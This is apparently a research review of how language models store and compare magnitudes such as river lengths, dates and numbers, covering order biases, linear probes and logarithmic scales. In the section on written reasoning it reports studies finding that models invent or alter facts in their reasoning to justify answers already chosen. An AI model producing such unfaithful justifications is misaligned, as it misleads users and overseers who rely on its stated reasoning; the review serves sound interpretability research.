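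For the larger models, a single process could produce the same pattern. Take the earlier formula for noisy ranks and add a constant β that favours the first name:

P(first name chosen) = Φ((m(a) − m(b) + β)/σ)

Suppose a model's comparisons have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 3 ranks and a bias β of 3 ranks toward the item mentioned first. If two items are one rank apart, the model picks the higher one 91% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. With six ranks between them, the figures are 99.9% and 84%. Close pairs would seem to depend on mention order and distant pairs on value, although the model compares both in the same way. This explanation works less well for the smallest models, where the gap between the values made almost no difference, so their comparisons seem to make very little use of the magnitudes they can state.

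A model could have learned the Danube's length as a phrase to repeat, and hold a separate, rougher magnitude for comparisons. So if a comparison disagrees with the values the model states, the comparison didn't use those values, but it may still have used other magnitudes.

The order in which two items are mentioned can affect a model's answer even when the model has nothing to recall. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gave models prompts containing two numbers written in different notations. In one set-up, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B simply answered with the second number, although linear probes could recover more about the numbers than the answers showed. Order hardly affected GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model. When the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had near-chance accuracy, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller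 version were 75–85% accurate.

### Written reasoning and larger models

Letting a model write out its reasoning should make it easy to state both values and compare them. Lehmann and colleagues tried this with the three Qwen3 models. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly as much. The surface cues had almost no effect in the two larger models, but mention order still had a large effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

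Consistency remained well short of 100%, partly because the values in the model's reasoning often differed from those it gave when asked for them directly. In the Breg and Krka example, which comes from this test, Qwen3-32B reasoned that the Krka was around 70 kilometres long and the Breg perhaps 30. Those values fit its answer, but it had given 120 kilometres for the Breg when asked about that river separately. In many other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

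Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found the same behaviour in larger commercial models. They had the models reason before answering questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Answering yes to both, or no to both, violates asymmetry. Their 4,834 pairs covered dates, lengths, areas and geographical positions, mostly for fairly obscure items. The two values in each pair differed by at least 5% of the attribute's range, so near-ties were not the main cause of the contradictions.

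The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as contradictory only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%. These figures exclude occasional contradictions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

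The models often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving one film two different release dates. Among models with enough contradictory pairs to analyse, a median of 52% of those pairs involved changed facts alone. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models mostly justify a conclusion they already lean towards, but they acknowledge that a different wording might elicit different facts. In either case, the value a model states can depend on the comparison it is making, so it is not a fixed reading of a stored magnitude.

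### How the cues arise during training

Popularity and mention order also affect models' choices at different times in training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied nine comparisons, including country area, birth year and film release year. They predicted each model's choices from how often each name had appeared in its training text so far, the names' positions in the question and the true values, and measured how much each factor contributed. Models first favoured the more frequent name, then the name in a fixed position, and only later the correct one.

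At the earliest available checkpoint of OLMo-2-32B, after 9 billion training tokens, name frequency mattered most in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model wasn't just showing partial knowledge of the values. Choosing by frequency still ranks the items, whereas choosing by position gives no ranking because the answer changes when the names are swapped. After 84 billion tokens, the model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of the birth-year pairs.

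At the end of the main training stage, after 5 trillion tokens, OLMo-2-32B was right in both orders on 78.1% of the country-area pairs and wrong in both on 9.1%, while its answer depended on the order for the remaining 12.8%. For university enrolment, its answer still depended on the order for 37.5% of pairs, so a model may rely on magnitudes much more for one attribute than for another.

On country area, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never got past the position phase. Chan and colleagues suggest that these models lacked the capacity to learn the task. Lehmann and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of both models and found that the models' stated values ranked items better than their direct answers did. That test used country populations instead of areas, but it suggests that small models may have trouble with the comparison even when they have usable values.

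Chan and colleagues also trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, adding sentences that stated correct comparisons to the training text. The models stayed in the position phase when these sentences made up 0.01% of the text, but learned to compare when they made up 0.1%. Making all countries about equally frequent in the text weakened the early preference for frequent names and sped up learning.

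In another run, where comparisons made up 1% of the text, the researchers left out a fifth of the country pairs. The true areas came to predict the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the pairs it was trained on. A model that had only memorized each pair separately would have had to guess. However, the trained pairs gave plenty of information about each country's rank, because a large country wins most of its comparisons.

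### Circular answers

If a model compares items by a stored magnitude, its answers should also not be circular, except because of noise. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts a violation when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and divides the number of violations by the number of possible triples. Coin flips would give a rate of 25%, since two of the eight possible sets of answers for each triple are circular.

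The order in which a prompt names two items can alone make a model's comparisons circular. If a model always picks the first item named, and is asked to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, it will rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024), a study of ranking text passages, dealt with this by asking about each pair in both orders and treating conflicting answers as ties. With this method, larger models typically gave fewer circular comparisons than smaller ones.

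Noise in near ties can also produce circles. With σ = 3 and independent noise in each comparison, the formula without β gives circles in about 20% of triples of neighbouring items. If the items are six ranks apart, the rate falls to about one triple in 1,800. Circles would therefore be strong evidence against a stored magnitude only among distant items. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a finding that circles are more common when items are close in quality, as expected from noise.

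Most of this research concerns judgments of quality or preference, not facts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when the models judged long answers to questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such inconsistencies. If it could, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The preferences broke this rule more than noise would allow in every combination of model and dataset, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b judging moral dilemmas.

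The result may not carry over to river length, which is a single attribute, unlike the appeal of the boxes of ornaments. Neither Lehmann and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues counted circles in their factual comparisons. Counting them for rivers of very different lengths, with each pair presented in both orders, would test the magnitude account without requiring the model to state numbers.

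## What linear probes recover from single items and from pairs

A model can represent a magnitude and still fail to use it in a comparison, so its answers can't settle whether it represents the magnitude. Linear probes test for it in the model's internal states. Some probes recover a quantity for a single item, such as the year a person died. Others recover a relation between two items from a state that comes after both names.

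### Dates and places from a name alone

The usual probe is a ridge regression. Given the states h_i of many items and their true magnitudes y_i, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ(y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise its training items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then apply the probe to items that they left out of the fit and calculate

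R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

where ŷ_i is the prediction for item i and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that always predicts the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R².

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to three sets of places and three sets of dates. The dates were the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. The states came from Meta's Llama-2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters), at the last token of each name. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did hardly any better than linear ones.

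In these tests, the name usually appeared alone. Adding a prompt that asked for the place or date made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Llama-2 therefore seems to produce a date by default when it reads a name, so it would not have to look one up after reading the question.

Gurnee and Tegmark also described how a probe could do well on a model that has no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country that only marks whether a place is in that country. A latitude probe could weight each direction by the country's latitude. It would then predict the latitude of the country's centre for every place in that country, but the map would exist only in the probe's weights.

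*Language Models Represent Space and Time* tests whether a probe has found a scale or only learned a weight for each group, by leaving out whole countries or centuries when fitting it. An item's error is the share of other items' predictions that fall closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error for world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from that country. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. For death years, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when a whole century was missing. A probe that had only given each century its own weight would have no weight for the missing one, so the evidence for a scale is better for dates than for places. It isn't conclusive, since a broader feature such as "medieval" could still help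 the probe place a missing century.

### What the spelling gives away

A name can give away its date. Blanche of Castile sounds medieval and Carl Sagan doesn't, even to someone who has heard of neither. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much spelling reveals by fitting regressions to counts of two- to four-character sequences in the same names, with no language model involved. Garg calls the R² of these regressions a floor and rates a probe by how much of the remaining variance it recovers:

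share recovered = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Items | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | R², spelling only | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 54% |

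In New York, the probes recover only what the names already reveal, perhaps because many names include a borough or a number. The 70-billion-parameter model may score better there than smaller models simply because it makes better use of the names, though Gurnee and Tegmark took its score as a sign that large models might eventually form maps of single cities. The evidence is strongest for the dates of songs, films and books, because spelling predicts them poorly. However, spelling may do poorly partly because the test items came from different creators than the training items.

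To judge how well a probe recovers an ordering, it helps to convert R² into the share of pairs the probe would rank correctly. If predictions and true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. An R² of 0.83 then corresponds to about 86% of random pairs, and the R² of 0.60 from spelling to about 78%. These figures are rough because death years over three thousand years are far from normally distributed, but they suggest that the probe's lead over spelling is smaller when the task is only to say who died first.

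### Numbers in addition problems

With numerals, the text contains the whole value, so a probe mainly tests how precisely the model's states preserve it. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number. Predicted and true logarithms were very highly correlated from the first layer on, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the right number.

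Both results are possible because the numbers cover a wide range. If each length is equally common, and the numbers of each length are evenly distributed, a probe that detects only how many digits a number has will reach an R² of 0.99. Predictions from the first layer of Llama-2-7B came fairly close to this, falling into bands for numbers of the same length. By the tenth layer, the predictions followed the individual values closely, and in late layers they became noisy again. A probe with an R² of 0.99 on such data may therefore be able to tell thousands from millions but not to put 4,127 and 4,812 in order.

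The same experiments show that a model may not use information that a probe can recover. Probes could recover a number's value from every later token in the prompt, including ordinary words. Zhu and colleagues replaced hidden states in Mistral-7B with states from a run with a different number. In the early layers, replacing the states at the number's digits changed the model's sum, but replacing those at the words around it had almost no effect, even though they also contained the value. In the middle layers, by contrast, shifting the last token's states along a probe's direction raised the model's answer in 73% of problems.

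### Training order, familiarity and fame

A model's states can also reflect an order that no text mentions. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases such as "sjdhf", so the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, using questions about each person's birth, death, occupation and so on. They then asked about every alias in wording the model had not seen and recorded its states.

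When the researchers averaged the states within each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay on a line in the order of training. A probe could tell held-out aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. It was less accurate on groups the model had learned consecutively, much like the symbolic distance effect. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the researchers shuffled the labels, skipped the fine-tuning or mixed the six groups from the start, so the probe was detecting an effect of training in sequence.

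It is less clear what this signal represents. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line, as expected if the line represents recency. But training three times as long on one group also moved it further towards that end, so the line may partly reflect how well the model knows an alias.

A short post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes a related explanation. In the same model, a linear map from the state at each token predicted the score the model had given that token before seeing it. R² was above 0.6 in most layers of the model's second half. If the model predicts recently learned material better, a probe that reads this score would also sort the aliases by recency.

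Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already tested for simple explanations of this kind. They calculated six statistics of the states, such as their length, and seven of the model's predictions, such as how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. For each set of statistics, they discarded examples until the two groups being compared had nearly the same mix of values. At most token positions, probes trained on the balanced examples did about as well as probes trained on a random subset of the same size. Balancing on measures of the text the model then generated lowered performance by several percentage points, but most of the signal remained. In *Fresh in Memory*, the conference version of the study, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2026) again concluded that losses and confidence do not seem to explain the effect.

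Another result suggests that loss is not the whole explanation. After 30 further rounds of training on all six groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time. Mixed training should even out differences in loss, though small ones might remain. But balancing can rule out only the statistics that the researchers measured, and they acknowledge that the direction may reflect some notion of confidence.

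A probe for river length has a similar problem with fame. Every alias in the experiment received the same amount of training, but a language model's training text contains far more about the Danube than about the Vilyuy. Earlier studies cited by Krasheninnikov and colleagues found directions for whether a model recognizes an entity and for how often facts about it occur in the training text. A length probe could partly rely on these directions.

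The popularity figures from Lehmann and colleagues' comparison questions give a rough estimate of how much a probe could gain by reading popularity. The more popular river was the longer one in 61% of their pairs. Under the same normal model as before, this implies a correlation of 0.34 between popularity and length, so a probe that read only popularity would have an R² of about 0.11. The R² would be about 0.29 for countries, where the figure was 68%, and about 0.53 for chemical elements, where the less popular element was usually the heavier one. Popularity alone therefore could not produce an R² of 0.8 for rivers, but it could account for much of a good score on atomic number.

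Testing on new items doesn't remove this confound, because fame also helps predict the length of rivers the probe has never seen. Control tasks with random labels don't help either, because they detect only memorising. Gurnee and Tegmark left out world places with fewer than 5,000 page views over three years, which excludes the most obscure places but leaves any correlation among the rest. Conditional probing, which Garg discusses, is a more direct control. It compares a probe that has only the page views with one that has both the page views and the internal state. The improvement shows what the state adds beyond page views. Another control is to test the length probe on rivers of similar fame.

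### Probing after both numbers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner probed seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers, a and b, were in the same notation, so their errors came from mixing notations. The researchers fitted three kinds of probe. A regression at the last token of each number predicted that number's logarithm. At the last token of the prompt, a classifier predicted which number was larger, and another regression predicted log₂(a/b), which is positive when a is larger.

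The magnitude regression was very accurate on these artificial questions. In the best layer of Mistral-7B, half of its predictions were within 2.3% of the true value. On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and R² was only 0.51. The probe's accuracy also depended on notation. R² fell to 0.56 when the probe was fitted to ordinary decimals and tested on scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the opposite direction. Only a probe fitted to both notations worked well on both.

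The comparison classifier was right on 93.5% to 98.9% of new questions, depending on the model. Yuchi and colleagues also tried comparing the numbers by subtracting one predicted logarithm from the other. This worked when the numbers were far apart, became less accurate when they differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other.

Subtracting the regression's predictions has several disadvantages on close pairs. Each prediction has its own error, and if the errors are independent and equally large, the error of the difference is √2 times as large. The regression also minimises squared error over numbers of two to nine digits, so its fit isn't optimised for small differences. Because one number in each pair is always in scientific notation, a regression that slightly overestimates such numbers will be biased towards ranking them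 as larger in every close pair. The classifier is trained directly on the comparisons, so it can use whatever weights best separate them.

The regression is less suited to comparing numbers than its median error of 2.3% suggests. If errors with that median were normally distributed, subtracting one estimate from the other would correctly order about 98% of pairs that are 10% apart. But the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors. The researchers report an R² above 0.998, which allows a root-mean-square error of up to about 27% because the numbers span such a wide range. With normally distributed errors of that size, subtraction would correctly order only about 61% of the same pairs, which is much closer to what the researchers found. An exact comparison with their results isn't possible because the 2.3% is for one model and the comparison results come from a variant of the data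 with more decimals.

A probe that predicts log₂(a/b) from the last token avoids some of these problems, because it makes a single prediction and is trained on the difference. It did better than subtracting two predicted magnitudes in every model, whatever the ratio between the numbers. In three of the seven models it performed much like the classifier, and in the other four the classifier was clearly better on close pairs.

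### When the probe does the comparing

A successful comparison probe doesn't prove that the model has compared anything. Suppose that the state at the last token of a question holds the lengths of both rivers, one along a direction u and the other along a direction w at right angles to it, each with length 1:

h = m(a)u + m(b)w + r

Here r stands for everything else in the state and has no component along u or w. A probe with the weights u − w then gives

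(u − w)·h = m(a) − m(b)

With lengths in thousands of kilometres, this probe would produce the following outputs:

| Rivers in the question | Along u | Along w | Probe's output | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube, Rhine | 2.85 | 1.23 | 1.62 | First is longer |
| Rhine, Dnieper | 1.23 | 2.20 | −0.97 | Second is longer |
| Rhine, Elbe | 1.23 | 1.09 | 0.14 | First is longer |

The probe is right every time, although the model has only brought two lengths to the same token. The probe's weights perform the subtraction, just as they contained the map in Gurnee and Tegmark's example of the countries. Testing on new rivers would not reveal this, because u − w works for any two lengths. Random labels would not reveal it either, because the probe would fail on them, as it should.

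The example requires the two lengths to lie along different directions. If both lay along u, the state would contain only their sum, which is 4.08 for the Danube and the Rhine in either order, and no probe could recover which river was longer. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that real models represent two magnitudes separately. In their addition problems, probes could recover either number from the states at tokens after both. A comparison probe on those states should therefore work, even though addition doesn't require comparing the numbers. Fitting one would be a useful control for any study that reports a comparison probe.

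In one case in Garg's analysis, a linear classifier compared numbers without any language model. Its only input was counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences in statements of the form "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", which Marks and Tegmark (2023) had written to study how models represent truth. It judged 99% of new statements correctly. The counts did not include the result of any comparison, so the classifier presumably gave one set of weights to the number words before "is" and an opposite set to those after "than", which amounts to subtraction.

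A stronger test uses a target that no weighted sum of the two magnitudes can determine. Suppose a researcher mixes "Is a longer than b?" with "Is a shorter than b?" and trains the probe to predict whether the correct answer is yes. For any two different lengths, switching the wording reverses the correct answer. A linear probe can add a weight for the wording, but this shifts its output by the same amount for every pair, so it can't reverse the comparison. If the probe succeeds on both wordings, the model must already have combined the magnitudes with the wording.

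Marks and Tegmark came close to running this test. When they trained a probe only on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. The probe's answers in the smaller model were nearly always reversed, which means it mostly detected whether the first number was larger rather than whether the statement was true.

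They also trained a probe on both kinds of statement together, then tested it on whether Spanish words had the right English translations. It was 97% accurate in both models, while Garg's classifier, which used only the wording, scored 49%. The probe's direction was the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones. If the states had held only the two numbers and the wording, this difference would have been close to zero, because the first number is larger in half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A direction of leftover noise is very unlikely to have sorted translations so well in both models. So the two models very probably worked out whether each comparison was true, at least for small numbers in plain words.

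The four models in which the classifier did better than the regression on close pairs provide weaker evidence of the same kind. If the last state held only the two log-magnitudes and some normally distributed noise, the classifier and the log₂(a/b) regression would have nearly the same direction. The classifier's advantage suggests that the state also contained something closer to a direct representation of which number is larger. Yuchi and colleagues also think that these models were probably carrying out the comparison. But the numbers in their questions were not normally distributed, so the two probes might also have differed because they weight close and distant pairs differently.

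### Probe accuracy and spoken answers

The same seven models did far worse than their probes when they had to answer in words. Yuchi and colleagues gave each model one solved example and then a new question. They also fine-tuned the models on 8,000 comparisons, first in the ordinary way and then with an added term in the training objective. This term trains a linear classifier, placed 90% of the way through the layers, to predict which number is larger, and it updates the model's weights along with the classifier's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

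| Model | Comparison probe | Spoken answer | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
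| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain more information about numbers than their answers show. This seems right for magnitudes, since the regression recovers them well from states the models already produce. It is less certain for comparisons, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, whereas the model had a single example, and the probe itself may have learned to subtract one magnitude from the other. When trained on the same 8,000 comparisons, the models reached 91.6% on average. A model that represents both magnitudes in usable form but hasn't learned to compare them across notations would show the same gap between the probe's answer and the model's own.

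The probe term raised the average from 91.6% to 94.8%, which removes more than a third of the remaining errors. The distilled Qwen model gained 11 percentage points, while the changes for the two Llama models were small enough to be chance on a test of 1,600 questions. Yuchi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the added term also trains the model on the correct answer a second time, at an earlier layer. The gain therefore shows that a model can learn to use such a representation, but not whether the model's stated answers depended on one before this training.

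## Whether magnitude lies on a straight, compressed or curved scale

A linear probe can recover the order of numbers whether a model spaces them evenly, places large ones closer together or arranges them along a curve. But the arrangement affects which pairs the model is likely to confuse when comparing numbers.

On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110. On a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 100 and 200, because log 20 − log 10 and log 200 − log 100 both equal log 2. Both scales rank the numbers correctly, so the difference shows only when there is noise. Take the earlier formula P(correct) = Φ(d/σ), where d is now the distance between two numbers on the scale. Suppose σ is 10 on the linear scale and log 2 on the logarithmic one, so that the model gets 10 and 20 right equally often on both:

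| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 1.1 | 84% | 55% |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 2 | Nearly 100% | 84% |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 100 | 1.1 | Nearly 100% | 55% |

Errors in comparing two numbers depend on their difference if the scale is linear and on their ratio if it is logarithmic. Psychologists call the ratio pattern Weber's law. Under this law, the smallest noticeable change ΔS in a stimulus of size S is a fixed fraction of S, so ΔS/S = k. The constant k, called the Weber fraction, is about 0.10 to 0.25 for people judging numbers.

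A theory called efficient coding explains why a system might use a logarithmic scale. Suppose a system with limited precision gives each range of numbers a length on the scale proportional to how often those numbers occur. If frequency falls as 1/n, the numbers from 100 to 200 occur about as often in total as those from 10 to 20, so both ranges get the same length, as on a logarithmic scale. Jon-Paul Cacioli, in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers in web documents and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. Under the same rule, this gives a scale that is compressed, but less than a logarithmic one, so the range from 100 to 200 would be about 1.7 times as long as the range from 10 to 20.

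### Measuring the spacing by distances

Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each item appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged each model's internal states for the item over the five.

The main method was representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience and doesn't require fitting a direction. It measures the distance between the model's internal states for every pair of items, then scores a theory by the rank correlation between these distances and the ones the theory predicts. For example, 100 is closer to 20 than to 200 on a linear scale, because the differences are 80 and 100, but closer to 200 on a logarithmic scale, because the ratios are 5 and 2. The 26 numbers give 325 distances,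 but these are not independent because each number appears in 25 of them. Cacioli therefore shuffled the numbers' labels 10,000 times to estimate the correlations expected by chance.

Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three domains and the 16 layers in each model's second half. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for linear. A power law, which allows milder compression, fitted durations best at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral. Cacioli later tested a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on numbers only, and logarithmic spacing fitted better there too. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) had reported similar compression after reducing the states to a single line.

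To measure the compression, Cacioli fitted the distances to |a^β − b^β| for numbers a and b, where β = 1 is linear and β close to 0 is logarithmic. For numbers, β was about 0.01 in all three models. Cacioli takes this as stronger compression than in any human sense, but such a uniform value may be the lowest that the fitting procedure allowed. As Cacioli acknowledges, rank correlations also can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions.

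The mix of units in the items could also explain part of the result for durations and distances. Cacioli found that the states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than the states for different amounts in the same unit. Durations in seconds are usually close to each other on a logarithmic scale and far from durations in days, so states that only grouped items by unit would produce part of the logarithmic pattern.

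### Comparisons and pushes along the scale

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. The ratio between the quantities predicted Llama's accuracy better than the difference did, and its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range. For Mistral, the difference was the better predictor, and the Weber fraction was 0.53. So of the two main models, only Llama followed Weber's law, though Qwen later did too, with a fraction of 0.18. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

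A Weber fraction of 0.20 also fits Llama's answers poorly. If that fraction means the model is right 75% of the time at a ratio of 1.2, a noisy logarithmic scale would make it right 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100% at a ratio of 3. Llama did better than that on close pairs and worse on distant ones, so many of its errors probably had causes other than noise in the scale, such as misreading an expression.

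On durations and distances, both models scored between 47% and 50%, which is chance. Cacioli concludes that a model can have a well-ordered scale and still be unable to compare items on it. That may be right, but questions such as whether 1 year is longer than 200 days also require converting units. Cacioli's published plan called for a repeat with a single unit if the states depended on units, but Cacioli did not run it. The question format may also have caused some of the failures, because Mistral was at chance even on ordinary numerals in this format, while both models compared numerals correctly more than 97% of the time in a separate experiment.

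To test whether the models used the scale, Cacioli shifted their internal states along a magnitude direction and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The main axis of variation among the states correlated above 0.80 with log magnitude, but the direction Cacioli used came from the probe described earlier. That probe's perfect fit to 26 numbers is no evidence that the direction is the right one, because many others would have fitted equally well, and Cacioli did not test them.

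At layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of random ones. The layers differed less in Mistral, where the ratio was 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at a late one. The paper gives the average change at Llama's layer 23 as both 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points.

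Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitudes in a form the model uses for comparison, and that later layers arrange them for predicting the text that follows. Llama may already have compared the numbers by layer 23, so a change there would come too late to affect the comparison. Or the later layers may use magnitude in a form that a push along one straight direction doesn't alter.

### Codes for digits

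Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent a number's digits separately instead of its value. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to map each digit t to a point on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

These probes recovered all the digits correctly for about 91% of new numbers up to 2,000. Accuracy was mostly below 20% when Levy and Geva used other bases, and below 1% when they placed the whole number on one large circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found digits in a circular layout, in the deeper layers of a model that reads numbers one digit at a time.

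A circle of digits has no lowest or highest point, since 9 is next to 0. Along any straight direction, the digits' positions rise for half of the circle and fall for the other half, so no linear readout can put all ten digits in order. To compare 375 and 325 from digit circles alone, a model would have to detect that the hundreds digits match and then compare the tens digits nonlinearly.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. For example, as the model completed "375 + 0 =", they moved the point for the 7 to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5 and make the answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. Moving the number along a linear scale instead worked less than 1% of the time. They conclude that the digit circles affect the output, but acknowledge that the model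 may also represent numbers in other ways.

A model may combine circles with a straight scale. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the states for the numbers 0 to 99 as a helix with one straight component that grows with the number and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the main axis of variation was close to linear from 0 to 99. When larger numbers were included, it had a sharp break at 100, so a straight scale for two-digit numbers may not extend to three-digit ones.

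Kantamneni and Tegmark then patched the fitted helix for one number into a run with a different number and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct sum. The full internal state raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the circles without the straight component by 6.83. Addition therefore depends mainly on the circles. This makes sense, because the last digit of a sum has to be exactly right. Comparison might depend more on the straight component, but they did not test this.

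In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Their probe, built from sine and cosine waves of many frequencies, identified numbers from 0 to 999 with near-perfect accuracy in most models, including numbers left out of the probe's training. Linear and logarithmic probes did worse. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely showed the wave pattern even though the model made almost no mistakes in addition. In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found similar waves in later layers and in ordinary text. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts often failed on ordinary text, which is a reason for caution about studies that use a few fixed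 sentences.

### Similarity between numbers as text

Digits also affect how similar a model rates two numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One is logarithmic and is almost exactly 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so it is 0.5 for 10 and 20, and also for 100 and 200. The other is edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200.

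The logarithmic measure alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and both together about 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic measure with the plain difference, the combined figure fell to 57%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

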